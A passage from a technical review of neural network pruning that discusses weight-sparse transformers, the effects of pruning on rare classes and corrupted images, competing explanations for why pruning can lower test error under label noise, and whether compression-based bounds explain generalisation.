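Ordinary graphics processors gain little from zeros in irregular places. Some can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this restriction harms the model more than removing weights freely. With this pattern, the SAFE⁺ version of LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 8.96 at 50% sparsity, higher than at 60% sparsity without the restriction.

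### Language models trained with sparse weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to predict Python code. The models were similar to GPT-2 and became sparse during training. The researchers wanted models whose inner workings people can follow, and did not expect sparsity to improve accuracy.

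Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the method sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and it gradually keeps fewer of them. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. To measure how easy a model is to understand, Gao and colleagues took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss.

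With the total number of weights held fixed, sparser models were less capable, as measured by their loss on the training task. But making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered the loss and also shrank the parts responsible for each task. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, so it can represent everything the narrower one can and more.

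As Gao and colleagues note, the positions then take more bits to record. Here the model with the longer description had the lower loss.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability. This range also allows a rough comparison with small dense models, if it applies to models with one non-zero weight in 1,000 and if computing is proportional to the total number of weights, zeros included. At the upper end, the comparable dense model would have about as many weights as the sparse one has non-zero weights, so sparsity would not have reduced the number of non-zero weights needed. At the lower end, the dense model would need ten times as many. Gao and colleagues think networks with irregular sparsity are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and say it remains hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the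 models understandable.

### Rare classes and unusual examples

A pruned network's average test accuracy can stay about the same even if the network gets much worse on some kinds of image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with the same number of validation images. If pruning reduced a network's accuracy from 76% to zero on ten classes and left the others unchanged, average accuracy would fall by less than 0.8 points. Most of the results above would not show such a drop in individual classes.

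Hoefler and colleagues describe two studies by Hooker and colleagues of how compression affects accuracy on individual classes. Removing the smallest weights reduced accuracy on a few classes far more than it reduced average accuracy, and those classes typically had fewer training examples. Storing the weights in fewer bits had a much smaller effect on individual classes. Two networks with the same average accuracy can therefore make different errors, depending on how they were compressed.

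In the other study, Hooker and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then pruned it to 95% sparsity. Few of the men in the collection are blond. The rate at which the network wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for everyone else. These increases are relative, so an error rate of 2% for men would become about 3%, which might change the overall accuracy very little.

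### Images from a different source

Hooker and colleagues also tested pruned networks on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, and on unaltered photographs that are unusually difficult for networks to classify. The pruned networks were significantly more brittle than dense networks on both.

Lee and colleagues measured test error at extreme sparsity on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and snow. At medium corruption strength, the average error of networks pruned with ADMM rose from 29.9% at 90% sparsity to 40.8% at 99%. With SAFE, which searches for flat solutions, it rose from 26.0% to 34.0%.

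Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different way of choosing which weights to remove. They work on domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several sources of images and then has to classify images from a source it has never seen. In one common benchmark the sources are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their method checks whether the training sources push each weight in the same direction. It tends to keep the weights for which they do, since these probably encode something the sources share, and is more likely to remove weights that the sources push in opposite directions.

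In reported results on five benchmarks, networks at 40% to 60% sparsity were more accurate on unseen sources than dense networks. At 80% sparsity the pruned networks kept more than 98% of the dense accuracy, so an accuracy of 70% would stay above 68.6%. They also did significantly better than networks pruned by weight size.

These findings are compatible with those of Hooker and colleagues, who removed the smallest weights regardless of what they encoded. A weight's size does not show whether it is useful beyond the training sources, whereas agreement between sources is direct evidence of this. But the gain is then hard to credit to sparsity, because pruning by agreement uses information about which weights transfer. A dense network might benefit just as much if training used the same information to shrink the unhelpful weights without removing them.

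## Why pruning sometimes lowers test error

Pruned networks are sometimes more accurate than the dense networks they came from, usually by a little when the training labels are clean and by a lot when many are wrong. Researchers have tested some of the proposed explanations with controlled experiments, but have only correlational evidence for others.

### The old explanation

The oldest explanation is that a network with fewer weights overfits less. In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla argued in *Optimal Brain Damage* that, for a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights does badly on new data and one with too few cannot represent the data accurately. Pruning was a way to find a good size in between. They used the number of non-zero weights as a rough measure of complexity and connected it to description length, because a network with a short description has presumably captured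 the essence of the data.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork soon made the stronger claim that networks would overfit unless engineers removed weights. In a follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues stated the general principle that if two models fit the observed data equally well, the one with fewer parameters should do better on test data.

Le Cun and colleagues pruned a digit classifier with 2,578 weights. With retraining, its test performance stayed almost the same until they had removed about 60% of the weights. Hassibi and Stork cut NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell by 11%. But they also retrained it along the way and don't report how the full network would have done with the same extra training.

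These networks were also tiny by modern standards. In the digit experiment of Belkin and colleagues, the interpolation threshold was about one weight per image per class. By that rule, the threshold for Le Cun and colleagues, who trained on 9,300 digits, would be about 93,000 weights, far more than their network had. Below the threshold, removing weights can reduce overfitting. VGG-16, with about 14.7 million weights, is some 30 times above the corresponding threshold for CIFAR-10. Above the threshold, larger networks tend to do better, so removing weights ought to raise test error, yet moderate pruning often lowers it.

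Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) test the old explanation, which they call the size-reduction hypothesis, in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*.

### The same schedule without pruning

They use iterative magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding. The learning rate sets the size of the weight updates, and training usually lowers it in stages. The method trains a network to the end, removes the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitude, resets the learning rate to its value from early in training, and trains the weights that are left from their current values. It repeats this cycle until the network is sparse enough.

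Repeated pruning adds a lot of training. The dense VGG-16 trains for 160 epochs. Pruning it to 1% of its weights takes about 21 rounds, which brings the total to more than 3,300 epochs.

As a control, Jin and colleagues trained a dense network for the same number of epochs and with the same learning-rate schedule, but without pruning. On CIFAR-10, its test error was indistinguishable from that of the pruned VGG-16 whenever the pruned network kept more than 1% of its weights. This suggests that removing weights did not cause the improvement.

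The table gives test errors for all five image tasks, with clean labels. Each method's error is for the sparsity or training length that did best on separate validation images.

| Network and data | Dense, ordinary training | Dense, extended training | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
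| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | not listed | 23.4% | 23.4% |

The gains from pruning are less than one percentage point in every row of the table, and extended training matches or beats them. Four other versions of pruning, including one that removes weights at random, gave similar results. The one exception was LeNet when the method also reset the weights to their early values, as in the lottery ticket experiments. This lowered its error to 1.5%, which extended training did not match.

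This is good evidence against the size-reduction hypothesis for clean labels, though the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of training length. The dense network trained for longer and also went through repeated jumps in learning rate, and either might have helped. The standard for calling two results equal is also loose, since each result is an average of three runs and two results count as different only if their averages are at least one standard deviation apart.

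To see what the extra training did, Jin and colleagues compared the loss of the dense and pruned networks on individual training images. They ranked the images by how far a partly trained network's predictions were from the label, a score that earlier work had linked to an image's influence on the final network. At the best sparsity, the pruned networks fitted the training images at least as well as the dense ones, and the improvement was largest on the high-scoring images. The pruned networks did better on new data while fitting the training data more closely, which is the opposite of what the old explanation predicts.

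To check whether those images mattered, they then removed the 20% of training images whose loss had improved most and trained a dense network on the rest. On four of the five tasks, test error was 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than when they removed a random 20%.

### Wrong labels

At high sparsity, pruned networks can fit the training images worse than their dense versions and still have lower test error, as VGG-16 did on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity and ResNet-20 did at 83%. Across their datasets, Jin and colleagues found that the images on which pruning hurt performance most were mainly unusual pictures, some with doubtful labels. One MNIST digit was a 5 labelled as a 3, and one ImageNet photograph of a wild boar had the label "tusker". Failing to learn such labels may lower a network's test error.

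To test this, Jin and colleagues gave a random share of the training images a label from another class. The table shows the test error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The fourth column is for dense networks with fewer units in each layer, using the best of a range of widths they tried.

| Wrong labels | Dense, ordinary training | Dense, extended training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
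| 15% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 26.8% | 25.3% |

The paper's text reports gains from pruning of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points when 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels are wrong, though its tables put the last gain closer to 37. Extended training accounted for nearly all of the gain on clean labels, but for only about 3 points of the gain at 30% and 60% wrong labels.

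Pruning to the best sparsity beat the dense network in 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and share of wrong labels, and matched it in the other two. Training the dense network for longer did worse than pruning in nine of the 13.

The loss on the mislabelled images shows that pruning kept the network from memorising wrong labels. With 15% of labels wrong, the dense VGG-16 typically gave the wrong label a probability of about 94%, so it had memorised nearly all of them. The pruned network typically gave it about 4%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing. On correctly labelled images, the typical probability of the right label fell much less, from about 97% to 73%.

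The gain also depends on how much the dense network had memorised. On CIFAR-100 with 30% wrong labels, the dense ResNet-32 gave the wrong labels little more probability than guessing would, so pruning had almost no memorisation to undo and lowered test error only from 44.0% to 43.9%.

If the benefit comes from ignoring wrong labels, a dense network trained without them should do as well. Jin and colleagues trained dense networks on only the images that the best pruned network classified correctly, for the usual number of updates. With 30% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 trained this way had a test error of 10.1%, against about 15% for the pruned network used to select the images, so sparsity was no longer needed once the images had been selected.

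Mild pruning can instead help a network fit wrong labels. With more than a tenth of its weights left, the pruned ResNet-20 fitted them slightly better than the dense network did. This may contribute to the early rise in test error in sparse double descent. It can't be the whole cause, because He et al. saw the rise even when they reset the weights before each round so that the extra training did not accumulate.

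### Narrower dense networks

The old explanation fits the results much better when some labels are wrong. The narrower networks in the table have almost no zero weights and got no extra training, but they still get most of the improvement that pruning gives. At 30% wrong labels, narrowing VGG-16 lowers its error by about 14 points and pruning lowers it by 16.

Pruning still had an advantage of 1.5 to 2 points for VGG-16. Some of this could come from the additional training that pruned networks get. When Jin and colleagues pruned in a single step and gave both kinds of network the same amount of training, the two had similar test error curves under label noise. The images whose loss changed most also overlapped far more than expected by chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that this benefit of pruning may come from having a smaller network in general.

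Results on other tasks were mixed. The two methods tied for ResNet-20, and narrowing was better by up to 4 points for LeNet. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, the paper's text gives pruning a 0.36-point advantage, but its table gives the narrower network a 1.4-point advantage (24.75% error against 26.15%).

The choice of which weights to remove mattered less than one might expect. Random removal beat removing the smallest weights in nine of the 13 tasks with wrong labels, but not for VGG-16. A method that keeps the most useful weights also keeps more of the network's ability to memorise, which is a disadvantage when labels are wrong.

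On clean labels, however, narrower networks did worse than pruned ones on four of the five tasks. Size reduction alone therefore explains most of the gain from pruning when many labels are wrong, but little of it when they are correct.

### Pruning as a source of noise

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, offer a different account for clean labels, in which pruning works like dropout. Removing part of a network disrupts the signals that later layers receive, and the remaining weights must adapt, which makes the network more robust.

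The instability of a pruning step is the share of its test accuracy that a network loses immediately afterwards. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the network has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so the instability is 25%. Most pruning methods try to keep this number low.

Their main experiments removed whole filters from the last four convolutional layers of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. Every version of a network lost the same number of weights and trained for 325 epochs, so neither final size nor training length could explain the differences between them. The versions differed in whether the smallest, largest or random filters were removed, and in whether this happened in many small steps or a few large ones.

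Less stable pruning was associated with lower final test error. The correlation between stability and test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG-11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18. Removing the largest filters in big steps gave ResNet-18 an error of 11.97%, compared with 12.35% for removing the smallest in small steps.

The correlation is only suggestive, because removing large filters in big steps changes more about a network than its immediate accuracy. In a more convincing experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues again set the largest filters of VGG-11 to zero, but let them resume learning after a set number of training batches. Pausing the filters for 50 batches, about an eighth of an epoch, gave a final accuracy very similar to that of permanent pruning, while pausing them for one batch gave no benefit. Adding random noise to the filters for about three epochs at a time, without removing any, also improved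 accuracy substantially.

They removed the returning filters again at the end of training to check that the network was using them, and accuracy dropped markedly. So the network had regained its capacity and kept the improvement. Like the extended training of Jin and colleagues, this controlled comparison shows that clean-label gains don't require a permanently smaller network.

Too much disruption from pruning does harm. When Bartoldson and colleagues raised the total share of weights removed from ResNet-18 from 46% to 59%, removing the largest filters became the worst choice, with 12.52% error. The original experiments also left out the usual methods for reducing overfitting, partly to make any benefit of pruning easier to see. When the networks were trained with the standard penalty on large weights and randomly cropped and flipped images, the pruned ones did not beat the unpruned baseline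 on average. A gentler pruning schedule beat it by 0.06 points, and on CIFAR-100 the gain was 0.13 points over three runs.

Noise from pruning seems to help mainly when nothing else discourages overfitting, which may reconcile the two sets of experiments. Jin and colleagues used standard settings, and their pruned networks did no better than dense networks that had the same training without the disruption.

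### Flat solutions

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the noise from pruning helps by steering training towards flat solutions, which tolerate small changes to the weights. Many researchers associate flatness with low test error. Flatness is also related to noise stability, the property that the theorem of Arora and colleagues relies on.

In the VGG-11 networks, less stable pruning was correlated with flatter solutions, and flatter solutions with lower test error. Flatness was measured in several ways, for example by how far the weights could move in the most sensitive directions before the loss rose by 0.1. The experiments never varied flatness on its own, so it could be a side effect of whatever lowers the test error.

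He and colleagues tested the idea under label noise with what they call re-dense training. They trained a sparse ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, then restored the pruned weights at zero and trained the whole network for another 160 epochs with a very small learning rate. If the sparse network had settled in a wide, flat region, small steps should have kept it nearby and its test error should have stayed low.

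Instead, the networks left their sparse solutions and overfitted severely. The training loss fell steadily along a straight line from the sparse solution to the new one, so the sparse solution was not a local minimum once all the weights could move. The new solutions were sharper than the original dense network's, and the sparser the network had been, the sharper its new solution.

This is strong evidence that highly sparse networks do well for some reason other than sitting in flat regions of the dense network's loss. It doesn't rule out a role for flatness among networks that share the same zeros, because He and colleagues chose not to compare flatness between networks with different numbers of weights. It also doesn't cover Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, which lost less than half of their weights and were trained on correct labels.

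The two experiments in which weights return are also consistent with each other. The returning filters did no harm when the labels were clean, because keeping the network small had little benefit there. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the returning weights gave the network the capacity to memorise the wrong labels, and the benefit of pruning disappeared.

Lee and colleagues come closest to varying flatness directly, by comparing SAFE with ADMM. To find flat solutions, SAFE moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where nearby weights also have a low loss. ADMM computes its update without moving the weights first. In a check on a small network, SAFE's solution was flatter than ADMM's, and its test error with wrong labels was much lower.

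That controlled comparison shows that seeking flat solutions helps a sparse network, but not that pruning helps because it produces flat solutions. If ordinary pruning already produced all the flatness a network could use, SAFE would have little to add. The label-noise experiment also starts at 70% sparsity and includes no dense network trained for flatness, so it cannot show whether sparsity adds any benefit beyond that of flatness.

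### Distance from the starting weights

He et al. reject flatness as the explanation and propose that pruning matters because it changes how far training moves the weights from their random starting values. Earlier work suggested that a network has to move its weights a long way to memorise wrong labels. A sparse network has fewer weights free to move, so it may stay closer to its starting point.

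Researchers have measured the straight-line distance between the dense network's starting weights and the trained sparse weights, counting removed weights as zeros. For a small fully connected network on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, this distance and test error both rise as sparsity increases, peak at about the same sparsity, and then fall until the network has too few weights to learn the task.

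The match is weaker for larger networks. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, moderately sparse networks had higher test error than the dense network, but their distance was no greater. He and colleagues suggest this may be because rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers changes the distance without changing any output.

The measure has another problem at high sparsity. If all the weights are zero, the network's distance from its starting point equals the length of the starting weight vector, whatever the data or labels. The distance must therefore approach that value as sparsity approaches 100%, so some of the fall at high sparsity might be due to arithmetic and not to less memorisation. He and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis that fits their curves to a certain extent, and they do not prove it.

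The evidence for the distance account is only correlational. A direct test would fix the sparsity, hold some networks close to their starting weights and let others move freely. In the closest experiment, Jin and colleagues either reset the weights to their early values after each pruning step or continued from the latest ones, then retrained. Resetting did better on 10 of 18 tasks and worse on two, and it helped most with wrong labels. For LeNet with 15% wrong labels, it lowered the error from 10.0% to 4.4%. Resetting may have helped by keeping the weights near their start and so preventing memorisation, but it also discards whatever the network memorised in earlier rounds, which could explain the result just as well.

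## Where compressibility and generalisation come apart

Pruning sometimes lowers test error, and a short description of a network can guarantee that its test error is low. These facts do not by themselves show that neural networks do well on new data because they are compressible. Lotfi and colleagues come close to that claim when they write that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways in which neural networks generalise.

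The description-length bound supports the claim that a network's test error is probably low if it fits the training data and has a short description in a code fixed beforehand. The stronger claim, that compressibility explains generalisation, also needs evidence that networks do worse when they are hard to compress, and that making a network more compressible, with everything else held fixed, lowers its test error.

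### Good classifiers with long descriptions

The bound does not limit how well a network with a long description can generalise. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about whether good generalisation implies compressibility.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images with their labels and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored image. It makes no mistakes on its training set, because every image is most similar to itself. But its description has to include all the labels, so a compression bound can't guarantee that it does better than guessing on new images.

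Such a classifier can still be very accurate. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, judged similarity by the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its final layer, and took a vote among up to 21 neighbours. With DINOv2, a large image network trained on other pictures, the classifier got 0.9% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. They proved an upper limit of 1.4% on its error rate by testing it on about 10,000 labelled images that it had not stored. A simpler classifier with a short description might give nearly the same answers, but failing to find one would not be evidence that the original does badly.

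The bounds are also lowest at the wrong network sizes. Lotfi and colleagues made a small convolutional network up to 48 times wider and compressed each version on CIFAR-10. Wider networks shrank by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly, so their bounds got worse. The network with the lowest bound had slightly more weights than there were training images, although much larger networks usually have lower test error. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that a better compression method might reverse the order. They also found that the total number of bits needed to describe the network and correct its mistakes on the training labels was lowest for larger networks than the bound was, even though both measures are based on the same description length.

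### Sparse double descent as a test

In the critical phase of sparse double descent, a pruned network has fewer non-zero weights than its dense parent and fits the same partly wrong labels, but does worse on new images. He and colleagues found that pruning weights at random also produces this effect. Random pruning gives the clearest comparison because a random mask fixed in advance adds no bits. At a fixed number of bits per weight, removing half of the weights therefore halves the length of the network's description.

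This does not contradict the bounds, which only give an upper limit on test error. LeNet-300-100, one of the networks in those experiments, has about 266,000 weights and is trained on 60,000 digits. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the dense network is essentially 100%. Suppose pruning removes the smallest 70% of the weights and the rest take 4 bits each. Describing the network, including the positions of the remaining weights, then takes about 554,000 bits. If it still makes no training errors, its limit is 99.8%. That is above the 90% error of random guessing, so the test error can rise or fall a long way without exceeding the limit.

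A better code would not help much, because the wrong labels take many bits to describe. If 20% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, then listing which labels are wrong and their values takes about 81,000 bits. A network that reproduces every label from the images must contain that information. For that many bits, the exponential formula gives a limit of 61%, so no network that fits all these labels can have a lower limit, except for rare samples.

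That limit applies to new images with the same 20% label noise, on which a perfect digit reader would have 20% error. Limits this high cannot show whether a dense network or its pruned version has lower error. Proving that one network has lower error than another requires an upper limit on the first network's error that is below a lower limit on the second's. A test on a few thousand held-out images gives both kinds of limit, while compression gives only upper limits.

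The same count helps explain why heavy pruning works. With 4-bit values, LeNet-300-100 must keep about 3% of its weights for its description to reach 81,000 bits. A network with fewer weights cannot fit all the wrong labels, however well it trains. In practice, networks stop fitting them while they still have more weights than this, because training does not use every available bit to store labels.

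Bounds can sometimes reproduce double descent. When Lotfi and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and increased its width, their bound got worse and then better again, like the test error. They fixed the number of trainable values at 35,000, so the description lengths probably differed little and the training error caused most of the change. In sparse double descent, however, the description shrinks while the training error stays the same, so any bound that depends only on those two quantities must improve. The bounds in the experiment were also between about 85% and 90%, and Lotfi and colleagues expected them to rise again at larger widths.

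### Networks that overfit need many bits

In a result that looks like the missing converse, Zhou and colleagues proved that if a training method overfits, with average test error well above average training error, the networks it produces take many bits to describe on average.

The proof can be told as a guessing game. For each of n pairs of labelled examples, a coin toss decides which example goes into the training set. The tosses contain n bits of information. Someone who has all the pairs and the trained network can guess the tosses better than chance, because the network is more likely to be wrong about an example it did not train on. The pairs alone contain no information about the tosses, so this advantage must come from the network. On average, the network must therefore contain at least as much information as the advantage requires, and no code can describe such networks in fewer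 bits.

The theorem, though, has the same logical direction as the guarantee, since "networks that overfit need many bits" is the contrapositive of "networks that need few bits do not overfit". Likewise, the description-length bound implies that a network with no training errors and a high test error must have a description long enough to make the bound at least as high as that error. The table gives the resulting minimum lengths for 50,000 training examples.

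| Test error, with no training errors | Minimum from the theorem (average) | Minimum from the bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3,700 bits | 10,900 bits |
| 90% | 37,900 bits | 166,000 bits |

The theorem gives smaller minimums because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it never requires more than one bit per example. Neither result implies that a network with a long description will overfit.

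Zhou and colleagues also tested the link directly by training ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with different shares of the labels randomised. The network reached 100% training accuracy every time. When they then pruned each version, it could lose half of its weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. At higher sparsities, training accuracy fell faster in versions with more random labels.

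A network's ability to lose half its weights is therefore no guide to how well it will do on new images. ResNet-56 has about 850,000 weights, so at 50% sparsity it still has more than ten weights for every training image. In principle, it could be pruned much further. The random labels of 40,000 images take about 133,000 bits, which a network with 4-bit weights could hold at 98% sparsity. The faster decline on random labels thus shows what this pruning method could preserve, and the counting argument alone does not predict where that decline starts.

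The evidence from shorter codes is stronger. Lotfi and colleagues trained networks in random subspaces on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, and the upper limit on test error was 100% at every subspace size. Networks in small subspaces could not fit the labels, and networks in large ones took more bits to describe than the labels did. This was almost certain to happen, because there are too few short descriptions to cover all possible label lists, and fewer than one list in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Compressibility therefore separates networks trained on true labels from networks that memorised random ones, which the number of weights cannot do.

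### Bounds that grow with more data

The most general objection to these guarantees concerns uniform convergence, the method behind most of them. A uniform convergence bound, which can be proved with a union bound, states that for most training sets, every classifier in some family has a training error close to its test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that such a bound can fail even for classifiers with very low test error.

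They first trained fully connected networks, with 1,024 units per layer, on different numbers of handwritten digits, stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. When they used ten times as much data, the test error fell to a bit over a third of its previous value, but the product of the spectral norms grew about tenfold. Two bounds that contain this product, including that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew almost fivefold.

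These figures are for networks that updated their weights after every example. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds did shrink as the data grew, but more slowly than the test error. This problem is smaller for bounds that count bits, because doubling the range of a weight adds only about one bit to its description.

### A good classifier with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. The training set has 1,000 examples in two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has one informative coordinate, whose sign matches the label, and a million coordinates of random noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one training step, which adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label. With the sizes Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the informative coordinate contributes 4 to the score of the correct class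 on a new example. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong on only about 0.004% of new examples.

A training example gets a much higher score, about 36, because the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. If the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the memorised noise subtracts 32, so the scores fall to about −28 and the classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong. Yet the reversed set is an ordinary sample, because the noise is equally likely to have either sign.

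A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unusual training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter of all training sets, at least half remain along with their reversed versions. The bound must then cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example in one of the remaining sets wrong. The classifier's error on that set is nearly 100 percentage points higher than its test error, so the bound must be at least that large.

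This holds even if the family contains only the classifiers that the training method produces, all of which have tiny test errors. Restricting the family in this way, the obvious response to the random-label experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, does not help here.

To see whether real training has the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as they added data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives a set as likely as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training points. The evidence comes from one artificial dataset, and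 they note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes a penalty on large weights, which is common.

### Whether the objection reaches compression bounds

Arora and colleagues say their framework departs from uniform convergence because it only requires the family of compressed classifiers to be fixed in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter list this bound, and that of Zhou and colleagues, among those based on uniform convergence. This is reasonable, because the proofs apply a union bound, or its PAC-Bayes equivalent, to the compressed networks. But the construction does not make these bounds fail, because compression removes the part that would cause the failure.

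In the linear example, one can delete the million noise weights and keep only the informative one. The resulting classifier can be described with a single bit, the sign of that weight. It makes no training errors, so with 1,000 examples the exponential formula limits its test error to 0.37%. It also meets the condition of Arora and colleagues, because making the remaining weight nine times larger gives a score of 36 on every training example, almost the same as the original classifier's. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that a bound on the simplified classifier is small. They object that it does not fully explain the success of the original, and that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original in this example.

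Fresh data can get around this obstacle. The method of Bazinet and colleagues counts how often the two classifiers disagree on unlabelled inputs not used in training. Here they disagree on about 0.004% of inputs, so a sample of 2,000 would probably show no disagreement. That result would limit the true disagreement rate to 0.23% with 99% confidence, and the original classifier's test error to about 0.6%. The memorised noise does not weaken this bound because it is unrelated to the fresh inputs.

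Nagarajan and Kolter point out another limitation of their construction: it exploits a sample error far above the test error, whereas users worry about a test error far above the sample error. A one-sided bound, which only limits how far test error can exceed training error, would hold trivially here because every classifier in the family has almost no test error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing methods are two-sided in practice. For PAC-Bayes, they show that two standard ways of obtaining a bound for a single network have the same problem. In the linear example, the resulting allowance for the gap between training and test error is at least about 22 percentage points. That is not vacuous when guessing gives 50% error, but it is thousands of times the true error.

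So the objection mainly affects attempts to extend a guarantee to the original network by proof alone. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compressing a network, adding noise to it or modifying it in similar ways may give better bounds because these changes suppress irregularities near the training points. If so, the compressed network is easier to bound because it lacks details of the original that have little effect on new data.

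### Description length measured during training

Another test of compressibility is whether it predicts the generalisation gap across many networks. Yang and colleagues ran this test using the regret of their prequential code, which is the number of extra bits needed to send the training labels in 40 blocks of growing size.

They compared the regret with several earlier measures of how much information a network retains about its data, using their 540 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the correlation of three of the measures with the generalisation gap, for both loss and error rate. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities follow a straight line exactly.

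| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in the weights and internal representations combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-100, the correlations across 99 networks were also above 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three fitted the training data badly, with training accuracy below 25%.

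These correlations are less surprising than they look. A network encoding the next block predicts labels it has not yet trained on. The code length is therefore the sum of held-out losses from networks trained on less data, and the later, larger blocks contribute most. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is roughly the generalisation gap in loss for smaller training sets. We would expect this to correlate with the gap for the full set. The regret is a useful predictor when no separate test set is available, but the correlation is weak evidence that a short description causes good performance.

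The low correlation for information in the weights alone is also weak evidence against compressibility. Yang and colleagues attribute it largely to the difficulty of estimating that quantity for networks with so many weights.

The study also leaves out the cases in which description length and test error are most likely to diverge. The networks differed in depth, batch size, dropout, random seed and the strength of the penalty on large weights, but not in sparsity. The proof that links the regret to a description length also does not apply when the trained weights almost determine the training labels. Yang and colleagues note that this happens under strong memorisation, which occurs in sparse double descent.

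A moderately pruned network that has memorised wrong labels would probably predict later blocks worse than its dense parent. It would then have fewer non-zero weights but a larger regret, so the two measures would rank the networks in opposite orders.

### Compressibility as an explanation

People who defend compression as an explanation for generalisation do not need every good network to be compressible. Lotfi and colleagues argue that real data are highly structured, which allows some networks to fit them with short descriptions. Shuffling labels or pixels destroys this structure, making networks harder to compress and worse on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* similarly argues that compression bounds already account for double descent and the success of very large models, as long as a flexible model has a mild preference for simple solutions.

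This account explains why learning from real images is possible at all, but it leaves much of the performance unexplained. The compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a third of its training images, while an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies only about 6% of new images. The short description accounts for much of the improvement over guessing, but the rest comes from details it leaves out, and no data-independent compression bound yet covers those details usefully.

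Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, raise the related objection that it is unclear when networks can be compressed efficiently. Their bound on the generalisation gap instead depends on the Rényi entropy of the data source, and not on the model. This entropy measures how evenly the source spreads its probability over possible examples. Its exponential acts as an effective number of distinct examples, which is a million for a source that picks evenly from a million possibilities. The bound applies to any training method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples.

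The generalisation gap is small when the training set is large compared with the effective number of distinct image-label pairs. Random labels make the gap larger because each image can appear with any of ten labels, which multiplies that number by ten. But exact repeats of photographs are rare, so the effective number for natural images is probably far larger than any training set. The bound would then be vacuous for CIFAR-10, although Suzuki and Wang give an example in which it is not vacuous.

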